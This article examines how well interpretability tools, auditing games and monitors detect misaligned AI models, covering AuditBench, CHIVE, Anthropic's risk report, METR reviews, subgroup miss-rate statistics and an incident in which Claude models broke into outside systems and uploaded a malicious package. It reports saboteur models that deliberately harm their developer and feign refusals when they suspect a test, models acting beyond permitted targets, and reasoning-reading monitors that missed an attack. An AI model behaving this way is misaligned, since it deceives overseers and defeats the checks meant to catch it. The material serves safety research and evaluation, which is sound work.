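On its own, the automated system flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts for each model, much as pooling accuracy figures can obscure results for a subgroup. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the game covers only the easiest cases. Because of spectrum bias, the perfect score in the game would be a poor guide to how well the audit would work against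 a model that concealed its sabotage.

Anthropic already relies on extrapolation from auditing games with planted behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that automated auditors uncovered hidden goals in tests, and that the company was using these auditors to help audit Claude 4.

### The planting method changes the score

A test on one model can't show whether a tool found the planted behaviour or only traces of the training that planted it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, either with examples of suitable denials alone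 or by also penalising confessions. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. Using ordinary chat, it named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many passages for the model under examination to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. The table shows how five interpretability tools, on average, changed the investigator's success rate compared with chat alone.

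| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of denials | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of denials | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

A developer who tested these tools only on models like those in the top row would conclude that they help, but on the models in the bottom two rows, the tools misled the investigator more often than they helped.

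Part of such a difference could arise because some training methods produce a stronger behaviour, which is easier to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until the models showed each behaviour about equally often. The tools' scores still varied widely. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which should make the test more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

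The more realistic training methods often made the behaviour hardest to identify. Activation oracles identified it 41% of the time in models trained directly, but only about 11% of the time when the researchers built it into a stage of the model's original training, and 16% when they trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the fresh model learns from ordinary-looking answers, so its training leaves fewer unnatural traces. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and larger models with dangerous behaviours could give different results.

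### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools on behaviours that arose in ordinary use. It introduces CHIVE, a system that runs a model on prompts taken mostly from real conversations, collects 30 answers to each, and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then makes various edits to the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour.

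In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake occurred in one of 30 answers, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Such experiments supply a reference standard because anyone can run the edited prompt and count how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues turned them into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. A second AI, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it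 could also query one of three tools up to five times. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models.

The table gives the AUROC for three different predictors.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
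| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the conversation, and two made Gemini perform considerably worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more queries, and after another AI spent a night improving the instructions.

The tools' output did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude predicted more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The autoencoder's text described famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name. But Gemma had copied the name from a default setting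 elsewhere in the prompt, which the predictor had given as the likely explanation when it saw only the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to audit because narrow training leaves something out of place. If a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look in its activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the auditor needs to find the connection between the two. The autoencoder's text stated that connection for only 0.6% of the true claims.

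The contrast with planted behaviours is not clear-cut. Sparse autoencoders had also given little benefit in AuditBench, so their failure here is not much of a change. The task was also to judge whether a proposed cause was the right one, whereas in an auditing game it is to find what is wrong with a model, and a tool might be better at suggesting causes than at judging them. Karvonen and colleagues reply that suggestions are seldom lacking. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In each case, the models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

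Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons why the result may not apply there. First, most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake, while system cards cover more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent these more distinctly. Second, system cards tend to make claims about what a model believed, not about what would have changed its behaviour. Third, their writers can focus on cases where a tool's output was unusually specific or surprising.

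Karvonen and colleagues don't regard these differences as a full defence. The claim that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the restriction alone, and that is a causal claim. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so a reader can't tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now.

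### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, unlike a volunteer's blood, which absorbs light in the same way whether or not the volunteer knows about the trial. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written various prompts. It often guessed "AI safety researcher" for the MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications.

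A model that recognises a test can spoil it in opposite ways. It may play the part it thinks the tester wants, in which case a detector trained on the results learns to recognise acting, or it may behave well until the test is over. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game came close to the second. An employee character pressed it to release another model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur stated its goal of harming Anthropic, noted that refusing would build trust if the request was a test, and asked, "Is this real or a test?" It then looked up the employee's supposed authority, found that it did not exist, and gave a refusal that would have counted as good behaviour to anyone who read nothing else.

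Developers can make tests more realistic. Anthropic updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, in January 2026 with better measures to keep models from recognising tests, and in March it described a way to score how closely Petri's transcripts resemble real use. It is harder to find out whether a model has recognised a test. Asking the model may itself suggest that it is being tested, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. An interpretability tool might detect awareness that the model doesn't write down, but Karvonen and colleagues give this as an example of a question whose answer no clean experiment can check.

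### What planted behaviours can establish

For some dangers, researchers have to plant the behaviour because they can't wait for models to attempt enough real catastrophes to test on, just as Owlet couldn't lower babies' oxygen to test its monitor. Planting a behaviour also gives researchers a known answer to check the tool against, at least about what they trained the model to do. They can also control how hard the test is by making the behaviour rarer, training the model to hide it, or adding harmless models with misleading quirks.

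Tests on planted behaviours can show that a tool can find a certain behaviour planted in a certain way. They are also useful for comparing a tool with a simpler method, which is how Anthropic found that a plain search matched its sparse autoencoder on one task. If a tool fails on blatant planted behaviours, there is little reason to trust it on subtle natural ones. Failure on a difficult planted case is harder to interpret because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a model directly trained to underperform may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

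Testing a tool on planted behaviours can't establish its miss rate for dangerous behaviours that arise in ordinary training. We can treat each planting method as a subgroup and measure a miss rate for each, but to combine these into an overall rate we would need to know what share of real cases resembles each method, which nobody knows. The worst of these rates is therefore a safer guide than the average, though some real cases may resemble none of the methods and could be even harder to find.

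## What AI safety cases and audits disclose today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, of which the most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. One part assesses the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic concludes that this risk is low.

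Anthropic avoids the term "safety case". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about an earlier report of this kind, the speaker explains that related fields use the term for rigorous methods grounded in decades of statistics, and that AI safety has not reached that level. The August report still consists of claims, arguments and evidence, so readers need to know what Anthropic tested its methods on.

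### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic treats misalignment it already knows about separately from misalignment it may have missed. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing ought to reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each category, the expected harm is a product:

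**expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop**

Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It rates the expected harm from the context-dependent kind as low, with less confidence.

This division concerns the test population. Many clean test results are good evidence against a fault that affects most inputs, but almost no evidence against one that the tests never trigger. A condition that is rare in tests may also be common in use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the condition could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested. Such a model would behave well in nearly every test and could misbehave in much of its real work, but its misalignment would still count as context-dependent under Anthropic's definition.

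Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and each involves an extrapolation.

| Reason | Cases it comes from | Cases it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models showed no such misalignment | Less capable Claude models | Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| Models trained to misbehave did so conspicuously | Planted behaviours | Behaviours that arise by accident |
| Misalignment would have shown up in training | Training tasks | Real use |
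| The alignment assessment found none | Test scenarios and trial use | Real use |

The company treats the evidence from planted behaviours and from training as weaker, saying that each makes unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Caution about planted behaviours seems right, because the AuditBench results varied so much with how the behaviours were planted.

Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic bases this claim on tests in which models were poor at reasoning secretly and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but likens results "in evals" to results "in mice", since a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's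 limitations, along with sudden changes as models grow, greater awareness of being tested, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of them would happen where the company's internal monitors are running, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one. Suppose monitors catch 20% of attempts on average and a model makes 20 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being caught, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. But a 20% average could also mean that monitors catch every attempt in one of five settings and none in the other four. A model that works in only one setting, equally likely to be any of the five, would then have an 80% chance of never being caught. Readers need the detection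 rate for each setting to tell these cases apart.

### The part interpretability plays

Anthropic has used interpretability in its reports as one kind of evidence among several. Its February 2026 risk report has a section called "Exploratory interpretability investigations", directly after one on exercises with model organisms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 from the same month (METR, 2026). In that report, Anthropic based one claim on an assessment that combined simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of trial use and external testing.

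Combining methods is sensible, but it makes each one's contribution hard to judge. If the interpretability investigations would have found nothing even in a badly misaligned model, the claim rests on the other three methods. To work out how much the investigations add, a reader needs their miss rate on comparable models.

The August report includes evidence from natural language autoencoders on whether models recognise tests. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of much of the report, finds this evidence somewhat reassuring. If the explanations of a model's activations seldom mention testing, its good behaviour is less likely to be an act. But Karvonen and colleagues noted that no clean experiment can check whether such a tool detects unspoken awareness. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real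 usage data when asked to. It remains uncertain how often they do so without being asked.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment shows why a miss rate is hard to obtain. A computation inside a model counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. According to the definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, this understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The reference standard may therefore not exist yet, and until it does, developers can measure a tool only against substitutes such as planted behaviours or visible actions.

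Descriptions of simpler tests can also be wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk update for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that overstated how much of its monitoring had been tested. Anthropic later corrected the update to say that red-teamers had tested one component, not the full system.

The intended-use population can also change after testing. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 rates alignment risk as low but acknowledges new pathways to harm since a related model, Fable 5, became generally available. Public release brings in users and tasks that a limited trial may not have included.

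### What outside reviewers could see

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, but redacted nothing.

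The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

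The two organisations agreed on the level of risk but not on how well Anthropic could measure it. This disagreement will matter more as models become more capable. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason will weaken even if models do as well as before on every alignment test.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined the same question for Mythos Preview. It uses "reliability of the assessment" to mean the chance that Anthropic would have detected a coherently misaligned model, which is one minus the miss rate. Redwood, too, considered the assessment not critical because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Before either review, METR (2025) thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious.

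METR had much more access for two documents it published in November 2026. For one, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

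METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on greater access but disclosed less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Readers can check the reasoning in the October review more fully, but that review rests on a single document.

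Details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially valuable. A description of the cases used to test a probe, including their languages, prompt lengths and planting methods, probably reveals much less, because it would not help a competitor train a better model. However, publishing a high miss rate for one subgroup could help attackers, which may justify giving some results only to reviewers.

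### Other companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning, and provided unpublished information about capabilities and monitoring. An outside body with this kind of access could ask all four companies the same questions about their validation populations.

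In its scheming inability safety case, Google DeepMind argues instead that a model lacks the abilities it would need to pursue a hidden plan, which testers can examine by setting it tasks. This argument doesn't need a tool that detects deception in activations, but it fails once models acquire those abilities. Google DeepMind researchers have also published separate error rates for the Gemini cyberattack probes on nine sets of prompts, which are some of the most useful figures on a tool that reads a model's activations. Those figures help show how well the probes catch harmful requests, but they don't rule out a misaligned model.

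In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking off the steps of a safety case and more time producing evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra worked on METR's inquiry into a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts it used, and Cotra presents this as an imperfect attempt to meet that standard.

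A claim that "interpretability found no evidence of deception" is imprecise in the way Cotra describes. Nobody can test it without knowing which tool the developers used, which transcripts they ran it on, and what result they would have counted as evidence.

### A search that left out some of the transcripts

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, which should have been sealed off from the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found three incidents in which a model had reached real systems outside the test.

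In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

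Even a perfect detector would have found only three of the four incidents, because the fourth was not among those 141,006 runs. Although the set was large, it contained only transcripts that somebody had already thought to include.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included training tasks, logs from subagents (helpers to which a model delegates work), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

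Finding all four again is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that the search rarely misses incidents. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also happened in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside company, with instructions to break into a target. A model that did something harmful during an ordinary office task might leave different traces.

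Having one model judge another's transcript is also risky, because a monitor that accepts a model's own account will tend to repeat that model's mistakes. In the most serious of the first three incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside computers installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed this incident because they concluded from this reasoning that no real harm was being done. The wider search did find the incident, so the weakness didn't affect every method.

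Anthropic's pre-release tests had also left out the relevant kind of case, a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added one. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

In this test, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, but in the original incident that belief was false. A model that attacks what it correctly takes to be a simulation may or may not attack a real system when the evidence about whether it is real is mixed, so Anthropic is cautious about extrapolating from the test. It regards building tests that give "a representative snapshot" of a model's behaviour in use as an open research problem.

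### How much weight internal evidence can bear

Anthropic investigated these incidents with interpretability tools and other methods, so the methods can be compared. In July, the company said that Claude attacked real targets apparently because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

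Experiments with edited transcripts gave the clearest results. Researchers showed each piece of output from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its permitted area about as often as before.

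For internal evidence, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a body of text. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic warns that the autoencoders' output can be fabricated and that the lens produces only single-word scores, so it gives more weight to findings that both methods support.

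Agreement between the two tools is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly detects a concept in 20% of cases, both will be wrong together in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20% if their errors are always the same. Their errors may well overlap because both tools read the same model's activations. Measuring the overlap would require transcripts in which the right answer is known.

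Anthropic places most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience doesn't guarantee accuracy, so these methods need validating too. When researchers told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

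Google DeepMind's researchers took a similarly modest view of internal evidence in 2025. Shah and colleagues' safety plan gives interpretability a supporting role. That March, the company's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, including in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and it gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

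Neel Nanda, who leads that team, argued two months later that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools make errors, and a researcher who has explained part of a model can't be sure that nothing important is hidden in the rest. He thinks behavioural tests also have serious weaknesses, since a capable model could recognise them. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

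The incidents give this argument some support. The monitors that read reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, but the filters that Anthropic runs on Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. Those filters were off, as is standard in cybersecurity tests. Layers help most when they fail on different cases, so a developer who claims that several layers together make a model safe should test them on the same cases and report how often they all fail at once.

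In an April 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that evidence of misalignment probably has to come from a model's behaviour, rather than its internals, to convince sceptics. People outside the company can understand a record of a model sabotaging its work, but to accept that a certain activation represents a plan to deceive, they have to trust a contested method. Interpretability could still help researchers find bad behaviour that they can then demonstrate.

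Greenblatt was writing about proof that a model is dangerous, but the same difficulty applies at least as strongly to a safety case, which needs evidence that the model isn't dangerous. A company that would hesitate to delay a release because a tool flagged a problem has little reason to release a model because the tool found none. Published validation results would help in both situations, since an outsider could see how often the tool had been right on similar cases without having to accept a theory of what activations mean.

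### What the laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty close to the one this problem calls for, but on a different class of systems. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It also refers to the people or groups on whom the system will be used. A system's instructions must describe its performance for specific groups where appropriate. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

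The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The Act does not require these developers to report results by subgroup.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers goes further on method. Its chapter on safety and security calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning the results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. That principle would apply to a probe tested only on short prompts, but the code doesn't specify which attributes to sample or how many cases to use. Companies send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

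California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require representative test data or subgroup results, so a developer could comply while saying very little about where it tested its interpretability tools.

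New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow the Californian law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also lets the developer choose the test population. Congress could still override such laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

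## How many test cases each subgroup needs

If the rules don't set the number of test cases, a developer can calculate a minimum from the miss rate it wants to claim, but it has to repeat the calculation for every subgroup the claim covers.

### What a clean result proves

A probe that catches all 300 attack requests in a test may still miss some attacks in use. If it missed one attack in 500, it would still catch all 300 more than half the time. Testers therefore look for the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with the result.

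If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probe catches any one attack with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading about operations with no complications. They recommend it for groups of more than 30 patients, because it is too rough for smaller ones. The table uses exact formulas.

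| Attacks tested | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If 15 of the 300 attacks were in Welsh, the test shows that the overall miss rate is at most 1%, but the Welsh miss rate could be as high as 18%. To claim the same 1% limit for Welsh, the developer needs about 300 Welsh attacks. Harmless Welsh prompts don't help, because they test only for false alarms.

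Comparing the rates of two groups takes many more cases than bounding the rate of one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%.

A small test with no failures proves little. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes running thousands of safety-test prompts five times each. One model had no failures on 4,923 of them, but in 150 separate runs of each prompt, it failed at least once on 790 of those. The later failures are consistent with the first result, since five runs without a failure only put an upper bound of 45% on a prompt's failure rate.

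Treating the upper bound as a best guess can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an old probe is known to miss 15% of Welsh attacks, and a new one missed none of the 15 it was tested on. A developer who compared the old probe's 15% with the new probe's upper bound of 18% would keep the old probe, although the new one is probably better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to cautious bounds in general, and recommends combining the test result with other knowledge of the risk.

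Kaur also points out that a clean test result places no limit on the miss rate in real use unless some assumption links the test to that use.

### Combined attributes

Attackers can combine attributes, for example by hiding a Welsh request in a long document and presenting it as fiction. If testers divide attacks by language, length, subject, number of turns and type of disguise, with four levels of each, they get 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. A test of 300 attacks leaves at least 724 combinations untested. A test of 3,000 attacks would average about three per combination, and catching all three would bound the miss rate only at 63%. Bounding the miss rate at 1% for every combination would take more than 300,000 attacks.

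In real test sets, subgroups shrink unevenly as attributes are combined. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients.

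Small groups can also make a system look fair. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in miss rates between these groups, but concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the system worked equally well for everyone.

### Ways to cope, and what they cost

A developer can choose a short list of subgroups before the test. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for subgroup analysis, warn against looking at the results before choosing which groups to test for differences, because some groups will look bad by chance. But a list made in advance may leave out the group where the probe fails, because nobody thought to include it. The toolbox also lets users set a minimum group size to avoid meaningless estimates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, caution that dropping small groups can exclude already marginalised people from the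 analysis.

Testers can also include more cases from the groups that matter most. For a test of chest X-ray software, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or as many as they could find. Even if the software missed none of 35 images, its true miss rate could be as high as 8%. Oversampling leaves fewer cases for other groups, and the testers have to reweight the results to recover the overall rate. Oversampling also relies on the testers' guess about in which groups failures would be dangerous.

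Partial pooling makes small groups more informative by borrowing from the others. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is a compromise between its own miss rate and the average:

**estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate**

The weight w is V ÷ (V + S), where V is the variance of the true rates between groups and S is the variance due to chance in this group's result. S falls as the group gets bigger, so the estimate for a large group stays close to its observed rate. If the average miss rate is 5% and true rates vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the estimate for a group with three misses in 15 is about 12%, compared with an observed rate of 20%. With 30 misses in 150, the estimate would be about 18%.

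Herlihy and colleagues found that pooling methods were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20%, and the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. An earlier method, from *Model-based metrics* (2021), gave even narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often.

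 NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes the same trade for AI benchmarks: more precise estimates in return for more assumptions.

For security, the main drawback of pooling is that it pulls the estimate for an unusually bad group towards the average, and attackers will look for that group. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more cases, but they are weak evidence that a small group is safe.

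Testing many groups also requires a correction. If a probe worked equally well in all 1,024 combinations, testing each for a difference at the usual 5% level would still produce about 51 false findings. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. For bounds that hold in 20 groups at once, this changes the 3 in 3/n to 6, so each group needs about 600 clean cases for a 1% bound. For 1,024 groups, the 3 becomes 9.9. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that can bound differences in performance over very large collections of overlapping groups.

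The effect of correcting for many groups depends on who has the burden of proof. If a probe passes unless testers find significant evidence of a problem, the correction makes passing easier, and so does collecting little data. A safety case needs a test in which the developer has to show that the miss rate is below a limit in every group. The correction then makes the test stricter, and small samples count against the developer.

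### Near-copies are not independent cases

The 3/n rule assumes that each case provides new information. Ten rewordings of one attack don't, because a probe that catches the first will probably catch the rest. A common approximation for the number of independent cases that a test is worth is:

**effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Here m is the number of cases in each family of related cases, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 600 measurements from 30 sources, with a correlation of 0.6 within each source, give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

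Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score between draws was 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation was about 0.74 within templates but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository, so testers have to measure it for their own material.

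Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that running the same prompt repeatedly also creates a family. A human attacker who adapts each attempt to the last creates one too, and Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial.

Language models produce near-copies even when nobody asks for variations. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked a model for a batch of five exam questions in each of 200 new conversations. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions closely resembled ones from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was 4%. Keeping a record of earlier ideas, rejecting close matches and steering the model towards neglected topics eliminated these repeats. But a varied set of prompts can still leave out the attacks that people would write.

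If a model writes 300 Welsh attacks as ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and the correlation is as high as in Qiu's templates, the attacks provide about as much information as 39 independent cases. A test with no misses then bounds the miss rate at roughly 7%, not 1%. The developer can't estimate the correlation from such a test, so the estimate has to come from earlier results. Without any, the cautious choice is to count each idea as one case, which gives a bound of about 10%.

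### When real attacks are rare

A probe with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong in most of its alarms. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, depends on how common attacks are:

**precision = a × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [a × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − a) × false alarm rate]**

Here a is the share of requests that are attacks. The table applies the formula to a probe with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

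| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks caught per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

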